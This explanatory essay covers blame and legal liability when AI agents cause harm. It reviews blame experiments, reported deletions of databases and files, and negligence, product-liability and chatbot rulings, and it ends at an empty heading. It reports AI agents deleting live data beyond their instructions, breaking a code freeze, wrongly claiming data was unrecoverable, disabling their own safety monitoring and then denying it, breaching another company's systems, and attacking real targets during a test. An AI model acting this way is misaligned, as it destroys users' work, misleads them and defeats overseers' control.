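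In all these studies, people were less willing to blame an AI partner than a human one, but they didn't always blame themselves more than the AI. In the first study, they put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, while in two later studies they kept more than half for themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants thought an AI had less freedom than a human colleague to act on its own judgment, and this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second study (5.3 of 12.2 points). The researchers found no sign that the effect came from participants seeing less of a mind in the AI or feeling threatened by it.

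However, the slider only let participants divide blame between the AI and the human, not assign it to the bank or the company that supplied the AI. A participant who thought software can't be responsible for anything had to blame the human, even if she held the supplier responsible. With a third option, much of the shift in blame might have been toward the company instead.

Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people who shared a decision with an AI tended to claim responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the AI for bad ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite seeming to point the other way, because people may pass blame to an AI and still pass less than they would to a colleague. Both situations differ somewhat from one in which an agent deletes a database, where the log usually shows that the agent ran the command. Carro and Lagnado found that people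 blame an AI more than its user when the AI has clearly chosen the harmful act.

### An AI therapist and the people behind it

Qiao and colleagues measured blame for each party on a separate scale and found that people can blame those behind a machine without blaming the machine less. They had 298 people read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after seeking support, either from an AI assistant called BeBetter or from a man named Ben on a helpline. The support was caring, scripted or uncaring. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI or Ben, the clinician who had recommended the service, and a founder named Alex. Alex had founded the company that developed BeBetter or, in the helpline version, had founded the helpline and trained its staff.

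People blamed BeBetter, the AI therapist, about as much as they blamed Ben, the human one, whatever the quality of the support. When Ben was uncaring, he got far more blame than Alex or the clinician, but when BeBetter was uncaring, its blame did not differ significantly from theirs. The parties got more blame overall in the AI version than in the human version. Since the therapist got similar blame in both, most of the extra probably fell on Alex and the clinician.

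The AI's involvement did not reduce the blame on Alex here. When BeBetter's support was scripted or uncaring, participants thought Alex was better able than BeBetter to foresee the harm, which is a reason to blame him under the Path Model. Qiao and colleagues suggest that people see a closer connection between a developer and an AI's behavior than between a trainer and an employee's. A developer has at least tried to determine what its AI will say, whereas employees decide for themselves what to say to a caller.

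Qiao and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the patient, because the subject was too sensitive, but some mentioned her own part in the outcome when they explained their answers. Across the human and AI versions, about 24% of explanations mentioned it when the support had been caring, 10% when it had been scripted and 4% when it had been uncaring. People therefore seem to pay more attention to the victim's role when the person or AI dealing with her seems to have behaved well. An excuse that makes an agent seem well-meaning could have a similar effect, for instance by leading people to ask why the user had no backups.

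### None of these systems excused itself

None of these experiments varied whether an AI made an excuse. The chatbot in Mello et al.'s first study did speak for itself, but that study measured trust rather than blame. GenAIZ never explains the deletion, and only the narrator says that GenAIZ assumed the old data was irrelevant.

These results can therefore only suggest how blame for the other parties would change if an excuse changed how much people blame the agent. When people rate each party separately, blame for the company will probably stay about the same, which would fit the prediction that an excuse helps the agent but not its maker. This inference is tentative because Joo made the AI seem more blameworthy, and making it seem less blameworthy may not have the opposite effect.

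When people have to divide 100% of the fault, any fault that an excuse takes off the agent must go to someone else. Suppose a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the agent, then cuts the agent's share to 5% because of its excuse. If she keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's rises to 11.2%, the company's to 44.7% and the user's to 39.1%. The company gets less than half of the 10 points taken off the agent, and the user and the victim get the rest.

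A juror who takes 10 points of blame off the agent because of its excuse might not share them among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to the blame each already had. The excuse may also change her view of the product. If she believes that the agent panicked, she may decide that the company should never have let it near live data, and give the company all 10 points. Researchers could test whether jurors more often do this or keep the shares in proportion by using Nguyen and colleagues' data loss story and having GenAIZ excuse itself to half of them.

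## How users, the press and companies have read agents' excuses

Nobody has run that experiment, but agents have repeatedly deleted people's files and publicly explained their actions. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. In September an agent deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files, and in November one deleted a law professor's lecture notes. A Swedish newspaper reported in October that an AI agent had wiped a television series. Nobody has reported any statement by that agent, so the case shows how people argue when they have no excuse to read.

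| What the agent did | What it said | Whom the injured party blamed | Whom onlookers blamed | What a company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted PocketOS's live database and backups | It had guessed and broken its rules | The agent's vendor and the hosting company | Mostly the agent, sometimes PocketOS | The host's chief executive said it shouldn't be possible |
| Deleted a developer's project files | "I broke something" | No one clearly; he admitted having no current remote copy | Mostly the developer | Nothing reported |
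| Deleted a professor's syllabus and notes | It had been careless | He warned people about giving AI tools access to files | The agent, or its wide access | Nothing reported |
| Reportedly deleted a finished TV series | Nothing reported | The broadcaster blamed human error and a failed backup | The agent | Nothing reported from the production company |

These cases show what people used an agent's words for, but they can't show whether those words changed anyone's mind, because nobody saw the same incident without them.

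### PocketOS and the list of broken rules

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X on April 25. By his account, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job the day before in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for tests. The agent found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. That Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who were arriving to collect cars.

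Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. It quoted an order in capitals never to guess, which may have come from PocketOS's project rules or from Crane's question, and admitted that it had guessed. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

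The agent's only excuse in this confession is that it guessed wrong, and it presents the guess as part of the offense. It may even have confessed to too much. The one rule it quoted at length forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a program that keeps past versions of code) unless the user asks for them, and deleting a database volume isn't a git command. The agent counted the deletion as a violation because it reasoned that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned. A careful employee would probably read the rule the same way. But an agent that wanted to defend itself could have pointed out that the rule didn't cover the case, and a model that tends to agree with an angry user is unlikely to do that.

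Crane used the confession as evidence against the companies. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane thought the agent's list proved that the rules had been in place and had failed. He called the confession "the agent on the record, in writing". He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Railway had let one request destroy a live volume without asking for confirmation. It had also issued an access token (a password for programs) that could delete data, though PocketOS needed it only for managing web addresses. Crane wrote that this wasn't a story about one bad agent, and he put off the question of whether the model's developer was also responsible.

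The agent's confession clearly didn't protect its vendor here, which is consistent with the second of the two rival predictions. But most of Crane's case against Railway would hold even if the agent had written nothing. He also had his own reasons to blame the vendors, since his customers were in trouble and he had already contacted lawyers. He said less about the part played by PocketOS, which had kept the token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup elsewhere. He answered that Railway had never warned him what the token could do.

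Reporters put more of the blame on the agent. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, called the agent "culpable" and reported that it had apologized, although the statement Crane published contains no apology. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* used "goes rogue" in its headline and, just below it, reported Crane's complaints about the companies. The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

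TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* was more willing to fault PocketOS, for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Crane says the agent was working in staging and went looking for a token by itself. If that's right, the criticism isn't quite fair, though nothing kept the agent in staging.

The Verge's short item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* gave the most careful reading. It advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot. Railway could check its own records for the deletion request, but it could not check whether the agent had really "guessed", so the caution matters more for that claim.

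Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that what had happened "1000% shouldn't be possible". Amjad Masad had said much the same about Replit. Crane was still "appalled" more than 30 hours later, because Railway couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable and Cooper hadn't phoned. According to Mallett, PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion.

### The developer who had no backup

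In September, a developer building software to analyze old stock-option prices asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs. He told it to make and test its changes on a copy of the project, which he called the mirror, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), and the eleventh required a new mirror.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports the developer's reconstruction. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the files they led to. It logged 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old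 mirror, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 came from his live project. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

The agent then confessed without making an excuse, writing, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." Craig posted the story on Reddit, where he kept repeating "This can't be real". He also admitted that he had no up-to-date copy of the project on a remote server, and the deletion had damaged the version history on his own machine.

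That admission determined how people reacted. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. A bot that summarizes Reddit discussions wrote that everyone was laughing at Claude's frank message, but that the community unanimously blamed Craig because he hadn't followed basic practices. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, ran the line "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees" under the headline. FAFO is slang for taking a foolish risk and learning the result. Opinion may have been more divided than the bot reported, since a short summary of 1,400 replies will leave out most of the disagreement. The forum was also for Claude users, who may like the product more than most people do.

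TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* was kinder to Craig, calling him "hapless". It described an agent "going rogue on your own files", although a script that follows links it should have skipped is an ordinary programming error.

The people who faulted Craig were right that a remote copy would have made his loss much smaller. But it wouldn't have prevented the deletion, and he had told the agent to leave the originals alone. Anthropic also had some capacity to prevent the deletion. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but that it works on Windows only if the user has installed a Linux layer called WSL2. Someone who applies the Path Model of Blame to both Craig and Anthropic would ask why he had no backup and why nothing stopped the agent from deleting the files.

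The frank message may have made Craig look worse, much as an AI therapist's caring support seemed to draw attention to the patient's own part in what happened. This is a guess, and Craig's missing backup alone could explain the reaction.

### The professor and the word "carelessness"

In early November, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), which reports his post on X, he returned to a message in which Claude admitted that it had deleted files and not restored them. He had lost his final syllabus for fall 2026 and his constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude said it had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, but hadn't made the corrections. It suggested recovering the files through Dropbox,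 where he stored them, and this worked.

The agent also wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes this, but also calls the agent "rogue" and says it deleted the files "accidentally". Readers therefore got two different explanations, because "rogue" implies that the agent defied its user and "carelessness" implies that it failed to pay attention.

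By Weiner's standard, carelessness is a weaker excuse than panic, and it is just as hard to verify. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it reached his files. The agent may have misread the request, its file-handling tools may have had a bug, or it may have had wider access than anyone intended. If a bug was the cause, the agent confessed to a fault it didn't have, and the confession drew attention away from the people who could fix the bug.

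Baude told the story to warn people about letting AI tools work on important files, and didn't treat the incident mainly as a question of the agent's character. His approach is close to Strawson's objective attitude. Cross drew a similar lesson, that an agent should have permission to change only the files it needs to, and that people should keep their backups where the agent can't reach them.

Cross gives Dropbox all the credit for the recovery. If Al Watan is right, the agent deserves a little credit too, because its advice was correct. Replit's agent, by contrast, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore his data.

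The timing of these statements fits the idea that an accusation helps draw out an excuse. Craig's agent wrote before anyone questioned it and gave no motive. Baude's agent seems to have begun with facts and a way to recover the files, and "You're right to be angry" reads like a reply to a complaint. The agents at PocketOS and Replit gave their long confessions only when users asked why. Four cases are weak evidence, though, and the models and the reporting differed.

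### A deletion without a confession

*The Challenge Sverige* is a Swedish reality competition that the channel TV4 planned to show from November 22. In October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished season had disappeared. According to its sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that TV4 at first confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said it hadn't heard whether an agent was at fault. After Aftonbladet's story came out, TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, said that no AI agent had "acted independently". She blamed the loss on the "human factor" and said that the big problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the whole season.

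Landymore observes that human error doesn't rule out AI involvement, since it could include giving an agent a bad instruction or too much access. He also jokes that it has become fashionable to blame an AI when things go wrong.

When there was no confession to quote, people argued about whether an agent had caused the harm at all. At PocketOS, the agent's admission settled that question for most readers, who could then argue about rules and backups. A confession can therefore be useful even when the excuse in it is worthless. But it can also settle the question too early, since a model that agrees too readily might admit to a deletion that a person or another program carried out.

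### How companies respond

A company whose agent has done harm can accept that its own design was at fault, point to a mistake by the people who used the agent or set it up, or call the agent rogue. It can also treat the agent's account as data and check it against the logs.

Cursor has admitted to a design fault at least once. Crane recalls that in December 2025 a user ordered Cursor's agent, in capitals, not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly called this "a critical bug" in the mode meant to restrain the agent.

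OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) goes further into causes. In July the company reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its pre-release tests had missed, and that it had paused the model's internal use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent with this weakness might tell its user that it had been careless, and the user would learn nothing from that. After OpenAI trained the model to remember better, the model kept to its instructions for longer. The post also presents the episode as support for OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages, so admitting a fault needn't be very painful for a company.

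A company's records can also reveal faults that no agent could have reported. In August OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, so it had a chance to foresee the harm.

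TV4's statement about human error and the failed backup is the clearest example of pointing to the people who used the technology, though TV4 was Mastiff's customer and made no AI agent. Developers tend to point to other people's mistakes more gently. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

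Claude may have a fairly good excuse for some of what it did, since other people caused its false belief. That doesn't fully excuse Anthropic, whose models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

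The word "rogue" comes mostly from headlines. Companies have good reason to avoid it, because a developer that calls its own agent rogue is admitting that it can't control what it sells. Crane came close to using it when he wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but he ran the company that was using the agent, and he still went on to blame the vendors. In another case the agent itself used the word. Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, quotes an agent's explanation that a command it had run by accident "went rogue" and deleted the user's source code. The agent described its own command as if the command had disobeyed it. The reply on behalf of Google apologized for the inconvenience, promised an investigation and recommended filing a bug report, but didn't endorse the agent's explanation.

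The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave the fullest example of checking. During a test in July, agents took what its *Incident Report* calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI said the test conditions were permissive, since the agents had internet access and some safety filters were switched off. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

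An obvious excuse for the model would be that it thought everything was fictional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". In a noncommittal first statement, Anthropic said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* adds that Anthropic was working with AISI to learn what the model had understood.

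By October both had looked more closely. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This seriously weakens the excuse, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed what it was told.

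Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a much harsher judgment than the company's first statement. Anthropic trained the model, so blaming it in this way doesn't obviously take any blame off the company.

OpenAI's reports from October show that a company with full access to its own agents can establish what they did and still be unable to explain why. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then denied it, and OpenAI judged the denial false. OpenAI suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Users therefore have good reason to doubt an agent that confidently gives a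 motive within seconds.

### What an agent should write after causing harm

Some agents already write useful reports. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reply to a user whose home directory had disappeared. Claude had read the user's log, and it gave the exact command and pointed to the two characters at the end that had caused the damage, all of which the user could check. Other agents write much less. An agent that wiped a developer's profile directory during a backup replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. Futurism describes an agent that deleted a family's photographs and said it needed to "be honest". It admitted a mistake, but wrote that its script had "thought" a folder was separate and empty, as if the script were somebody else with a false belief.

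A good report would state what happened, what the agent doesn't know, where the log is, and which people answer for the agent. Craig's agent could have written something like this:

> I deleted files from your live project, and I'm sorry. My cleanup script followed links from the old mirror into your project and removed 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 were from the mirror, and the rest appear to be yours. I have stopped and have run nothing since. I don't know whether you can recover the files, and I can't tell you reliably why I failed to check for links. The script's log is in the folder below. Anthropic makes this tool, and its support team can take your report.

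This leaves out panic, confusion and carelessness. If the agent had written working notes before it ran the script, it could quote them, because a user can check them against the log. Otherwise it should say it doesn't know its reason, even when the user demands one.

The agent shouldn't decide whose fault the harm was. It might get this wrong as easily as Replit's agent got the rollback wrong, and it would be judging the company that made it. The companies and the user's employer could write the line listing the people responsible in advance, and software could add it to every report along with the location of the log. For PocketOS, the line would have listed contacts at Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, and whoever at PocketOS had approved the agent's access. A company might use the line to remind users that they accepted the terms of service. Requiring the line to include a person at the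 company who can investigate would make this harder.

In experiments, people preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the user or the team. Those experiments didn't test a plain report, so they don't show that users would like such a report less than a confession, though they might. The report above also offers regret and an explanation, and it admits the act as plainly as a confession would, by saying "I deleted files" instead of "something cleared the data".

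Some users will find this wording cold, and some will think that listing contacts shifts blame, a complaint a few people also made about a chatbot's explanatory apologies. Putting the admission first should help, though nobody has tested the wording. The likable version also has a drawback that didn't arise in a game. Someone who has lost a database needs to know what to do next, and may give up on recoverable records if the agent uses its reply to describe how badly it behaved.

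Companies may still prefer agents that make themselves likable by taking the blame. If self-blame brings customers back, a company has little commercial reason to replace it with a report that gives them a log and the name of someone to complain to. Customers who buy agents for their staff can more easily insist on such a report, because they can specify its contents in the contract.

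## Whether a company can defend itself by saying the AI acted alone

A user who has lost data and can't settle with the company may sue. An AI agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so the user has to show that a company is legally responsible for what the agent did. The company may reply that the AI acted alone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to ban this defense, reported no case in which it had succeeded. But a company can make much the same argument in other ways, such as by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

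### Negligence

A company is liable for negligence if it owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that a defendant breaches this duty when its conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The court judges the conduct of the people who built, tested and released the agent. The user doesn't have to prove that the agent itself was careless, so the court need not decide whether panic excused it.

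The agent's statement "I panicked" therefore gives the company no defense to this claim, and it may help the user. It suggests a weakness in the product, so the user's lawyers could ask whether the company ever tested the agent on an empty database and why the agent could run such a command without approval. But the statement can't show what the company knew beforehand, so the lawyers would need other evidence of that.

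An agent's excuse may be more useful to the next victim than to the current one. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the company behind the first incident of a given kind can say it didn't know agents could behave like that. Kajunju was discussing criminal hacking law, where the argument is shaky because knowing that something might happen again isn't the same as intending it. The argument works better for negligence, which requires only that the company should have foreseen the harm. If a hundred users have sent a company transcripts in which its agent said it "panicked" and deleted something, the company can hardly call the next deletion a surprise, because the earlier deletions were a warning even if no agent ever panicked.

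Replit had some warning from Lemkin's earlier complaints, but these were about invented records and false test reports, which are weaker evidence that the agent might destroy something.

Even a user who proves the company was careless may not recover much. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses and limit the parties to the remedies in their contract. Software contracts usually limit what the seller owes, sometimes to the fees the customer has paid.

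### The employer's liability for employees

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised that employee well. If an AI agent counted as an employee, a user wouldn't need to show that any human at the company had made a mistake.

At a Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment" and include a confession.

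But an AI agent isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong of its own, so a court would have to extend the rule that holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs by analogy. The Assembly committee wondered whether companies would then argue that a rogue AI had acted outside the scope of its duties, a defense that shields employers from liability for some of their employees' actions.

Saying the AI acted alone would be a weak defense for most deletions. An employee who disobeys an order while doing a job is usually still acting within the scope of that job. If a delivery company tells its drivers never to speed, and one of them speeds to finish his round, the company still pays for the crash. Replit's agent similarly broke the code freeze while working on its assigned program. OpenAI's agents went further from their job when they broke into another company's systems, although they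 did it to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

Vicarious liability is the one legal theory under which "I panicked" might help the company, because the employer pays only if the employee was at fault. Many American courts make some allowance for a person who faces a sudden emergency that she didn't create. The bus driver who panicked when a cyclist swerved wasn't negligent if a reasonably careful driver might have done the same in that second. In that case the company owes nothing for what she did, but it may still owe something for its own carelessness in assigning her the route.

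An agent would have trouble getting this allowance for emergencies. An empty query result isn't an emergency, and the court would compare the agent with a reasonably careful worker, even if the agent was prone to panic. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work the Assembly committee cites, favor judging AI systems by external standards like this one, because the systems don't have intentions as people do.

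### Product liability

The maker of a defective product is liable for the harm the product causes, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, and the Assembly committee left the question open for AI. Product liability also traditionally covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and a court may not count a deleted database as property. A product liability claim is therefore more promising for a physical injury than for lost data.

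Where a product liability claim is available, "I panicked" amounts to a description of a malfunction. A California court can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The court can consider whether a safer design was practical. Replit advertised "the safest place for vibe coding", so it could hardly argue that customers should have expected its agent to panic. A safer design also existed, since Replit released a trial version of separate databases within days of the deletion.

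A design that lets the agent delete live data without permission is defective whatever made the agent do it, so the user wouldn't have to prove that the agent really panicked. A company that blames the panic helps the user describe the defect.

### Rulings about what chatbots told people

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada required passengers to apply before they flew, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

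The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A BBC article quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee attributes these words to the airline, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote them to describe what Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting. By his account, the airline had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument would be surprising even if no chatbot were involved, because companies are generally liable for what their human staff tell customers. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He also rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

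A German case had a similar result. The two managing directors of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The chatbot on the company's website described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds that qualification. A consumer association complained. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the company took the chatbot offline, adjusted it and admitted that its statements were wrong, but refused to sign a declaration that it would not repeat them.

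The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop on May 12, 2026 (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). According to ZWP online, a publication for dentists, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own business conduct and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the court held the two doctors responsible, but the judgment names their company as the defendant and the Verbraucherzentrale NRW as the claimant. The ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

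Aesthetify lost the case despite its admission and repairs. German competition law generally presumes that a business will repeat a violation until it signs a binding promise with a penalty for breaking it. An AI agent that writes "this won't happen again" gives the user no such promise.

In June 2026 a German court also held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defenses that users can check the answers themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

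All three cases are about false statements, and a chatbot's statements on a company's website are easy to treat as the company's own. A coding agent works inside a customer's project, at the customer's request and often with the customer's passwords, so its maker can argue more plausibly that the customer was using a tool. The Hamm case also has limited relevance to a claim for damages, because the consumer association asked for an order to stop, which German competition law grants without proof of fault.

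In the Replit incident, the agent's false statement that nobody could recover the database most closely resembles these cases. If Lemkin had believed it and abandoned his records, he could have argued, much as Moffatt did, that he had relied on wrong information from the company's own product. That claim might have been easier to win than one about the deletion.

No court appears to have decided yet whether a company must pay when its agent deletes data or does similar damage on its own initiative. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American ruling even on a case like Moffatt's. One reason may be that victims have often had little to sue for. Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026), and its policy manager said the agents had read no user records (MLex, 2026).

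### Laws that require intent

The argument that the AI acted alone works best where the law requires a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under current law.

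Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his remark in a summary of a Bloomberg article. This gap in liability is widest for crimes and for civil claims that depend on intent, such as fraud. A user who sues for negligence doesn't have to show that anyone meant to delete the data.

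An agent's excuse hardly matters in these cases. The prosecutor has to prove what a human knew or intended, so the company doesn't need evidence that the agent panicked.

### California's ban on the defense

California banned this defense in a law that took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban applies in any civil suit over harm the AI allegedly caused. Because it covers anyone who used the AI, it would also apply to PocketOS if a car rental firm sued over its missing bookings.

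AB 316 allows other defenses, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The version that legislative committees analyzed in spring 2025 did not mention these subjects. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence on them. The enacted text seems to give both groups what they asked for.

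Suppose PocketOS sued the maker of Cursor, the coding agent that deleted its database, in a California court. Cursor's lawyers might consider these arguments:

| Argument | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the data on its own, so the company isn't liable | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would take an access token from an unrelated file | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
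| The backups would have survived if Railway, the hosting company, hadn't kept them in the same volume | Allowed, as evidence about causation and Railway's fault |
| PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy elsewhere | Allowed, as evidence of PocketOS's fault |
| The error came from the model, which Anthropic trained | Allowed, as evidence of Anthropic's fault |

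A company that is barred from telling a jury that its agent acted autonomously can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the agent did something so strange that no reasonable test would have caught it. The two arguments are similar, and no published ruling seems to settle which evidence is permissible and which amounts to the barred defense.

Much will depend on whether a court asks if the events involving that particular token were foreseeable or, more broadly, if it was foreseeable that an agent might delete the wrong thing. California courts tend to ask about the general kind of harm, which favors the user.

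An agent's excuse could become evidence for either side here. The company might quote "I panicked" to show that the behavior was a freak event, while the user might quote it to show a weakness that would sooner or later cause damage. The company's use is riskier, because it invites the user to ask how many other sessions have ended the same way. (Whether a court should admit the agent's words at all is a matter for the law of evidence.)

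Arguments about other parties' fault can change how much each party pays, even when nobody disputes what the agent did. The agent can't take a share of the fault, so its vendor will try to assign as much as possible to the customer, the host and the model's developer. In the mock juror experiment, people who had to reassign an AI's share often gave some of it to the user or the victim, so AB 316 doesn't guarantee that the company pays for what its agent did.

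The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which backed AB 316, wrote that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for any harm associated with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill only removed a theoretical defense that nobody seemed to have used in California and that probably wouldn't work. If so, AB 316 may mainly save courts some time.

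### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that divides fault between a developer and a deployer by the "relative fault" of each, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains.

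This limit depends on how the deployer used the AI, so a developer can't rely on it just by arguing that it never intended the AI to do what it did. If an employer uses a hiring tool to screen applicants, as its developer advertised, and the tool rejects women, the employer has still used it as intended. The developer would have a better argument if the employer had used a shift-scheduling tool to decide whom to hire.

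The rule applies to suits alleging unlawful discrimination, so it doesn't cover deleted databases. It gives nobody a new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The enacted text concerns decisions in fields such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The provisions on fault take effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a party's own acts or omissions in discriminatory decisions of this kind. Without such a rule, a large developer could require a small customer to cover the developer's legal costs, however a jury divided the fault between them.

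### The European Union's product liability directive

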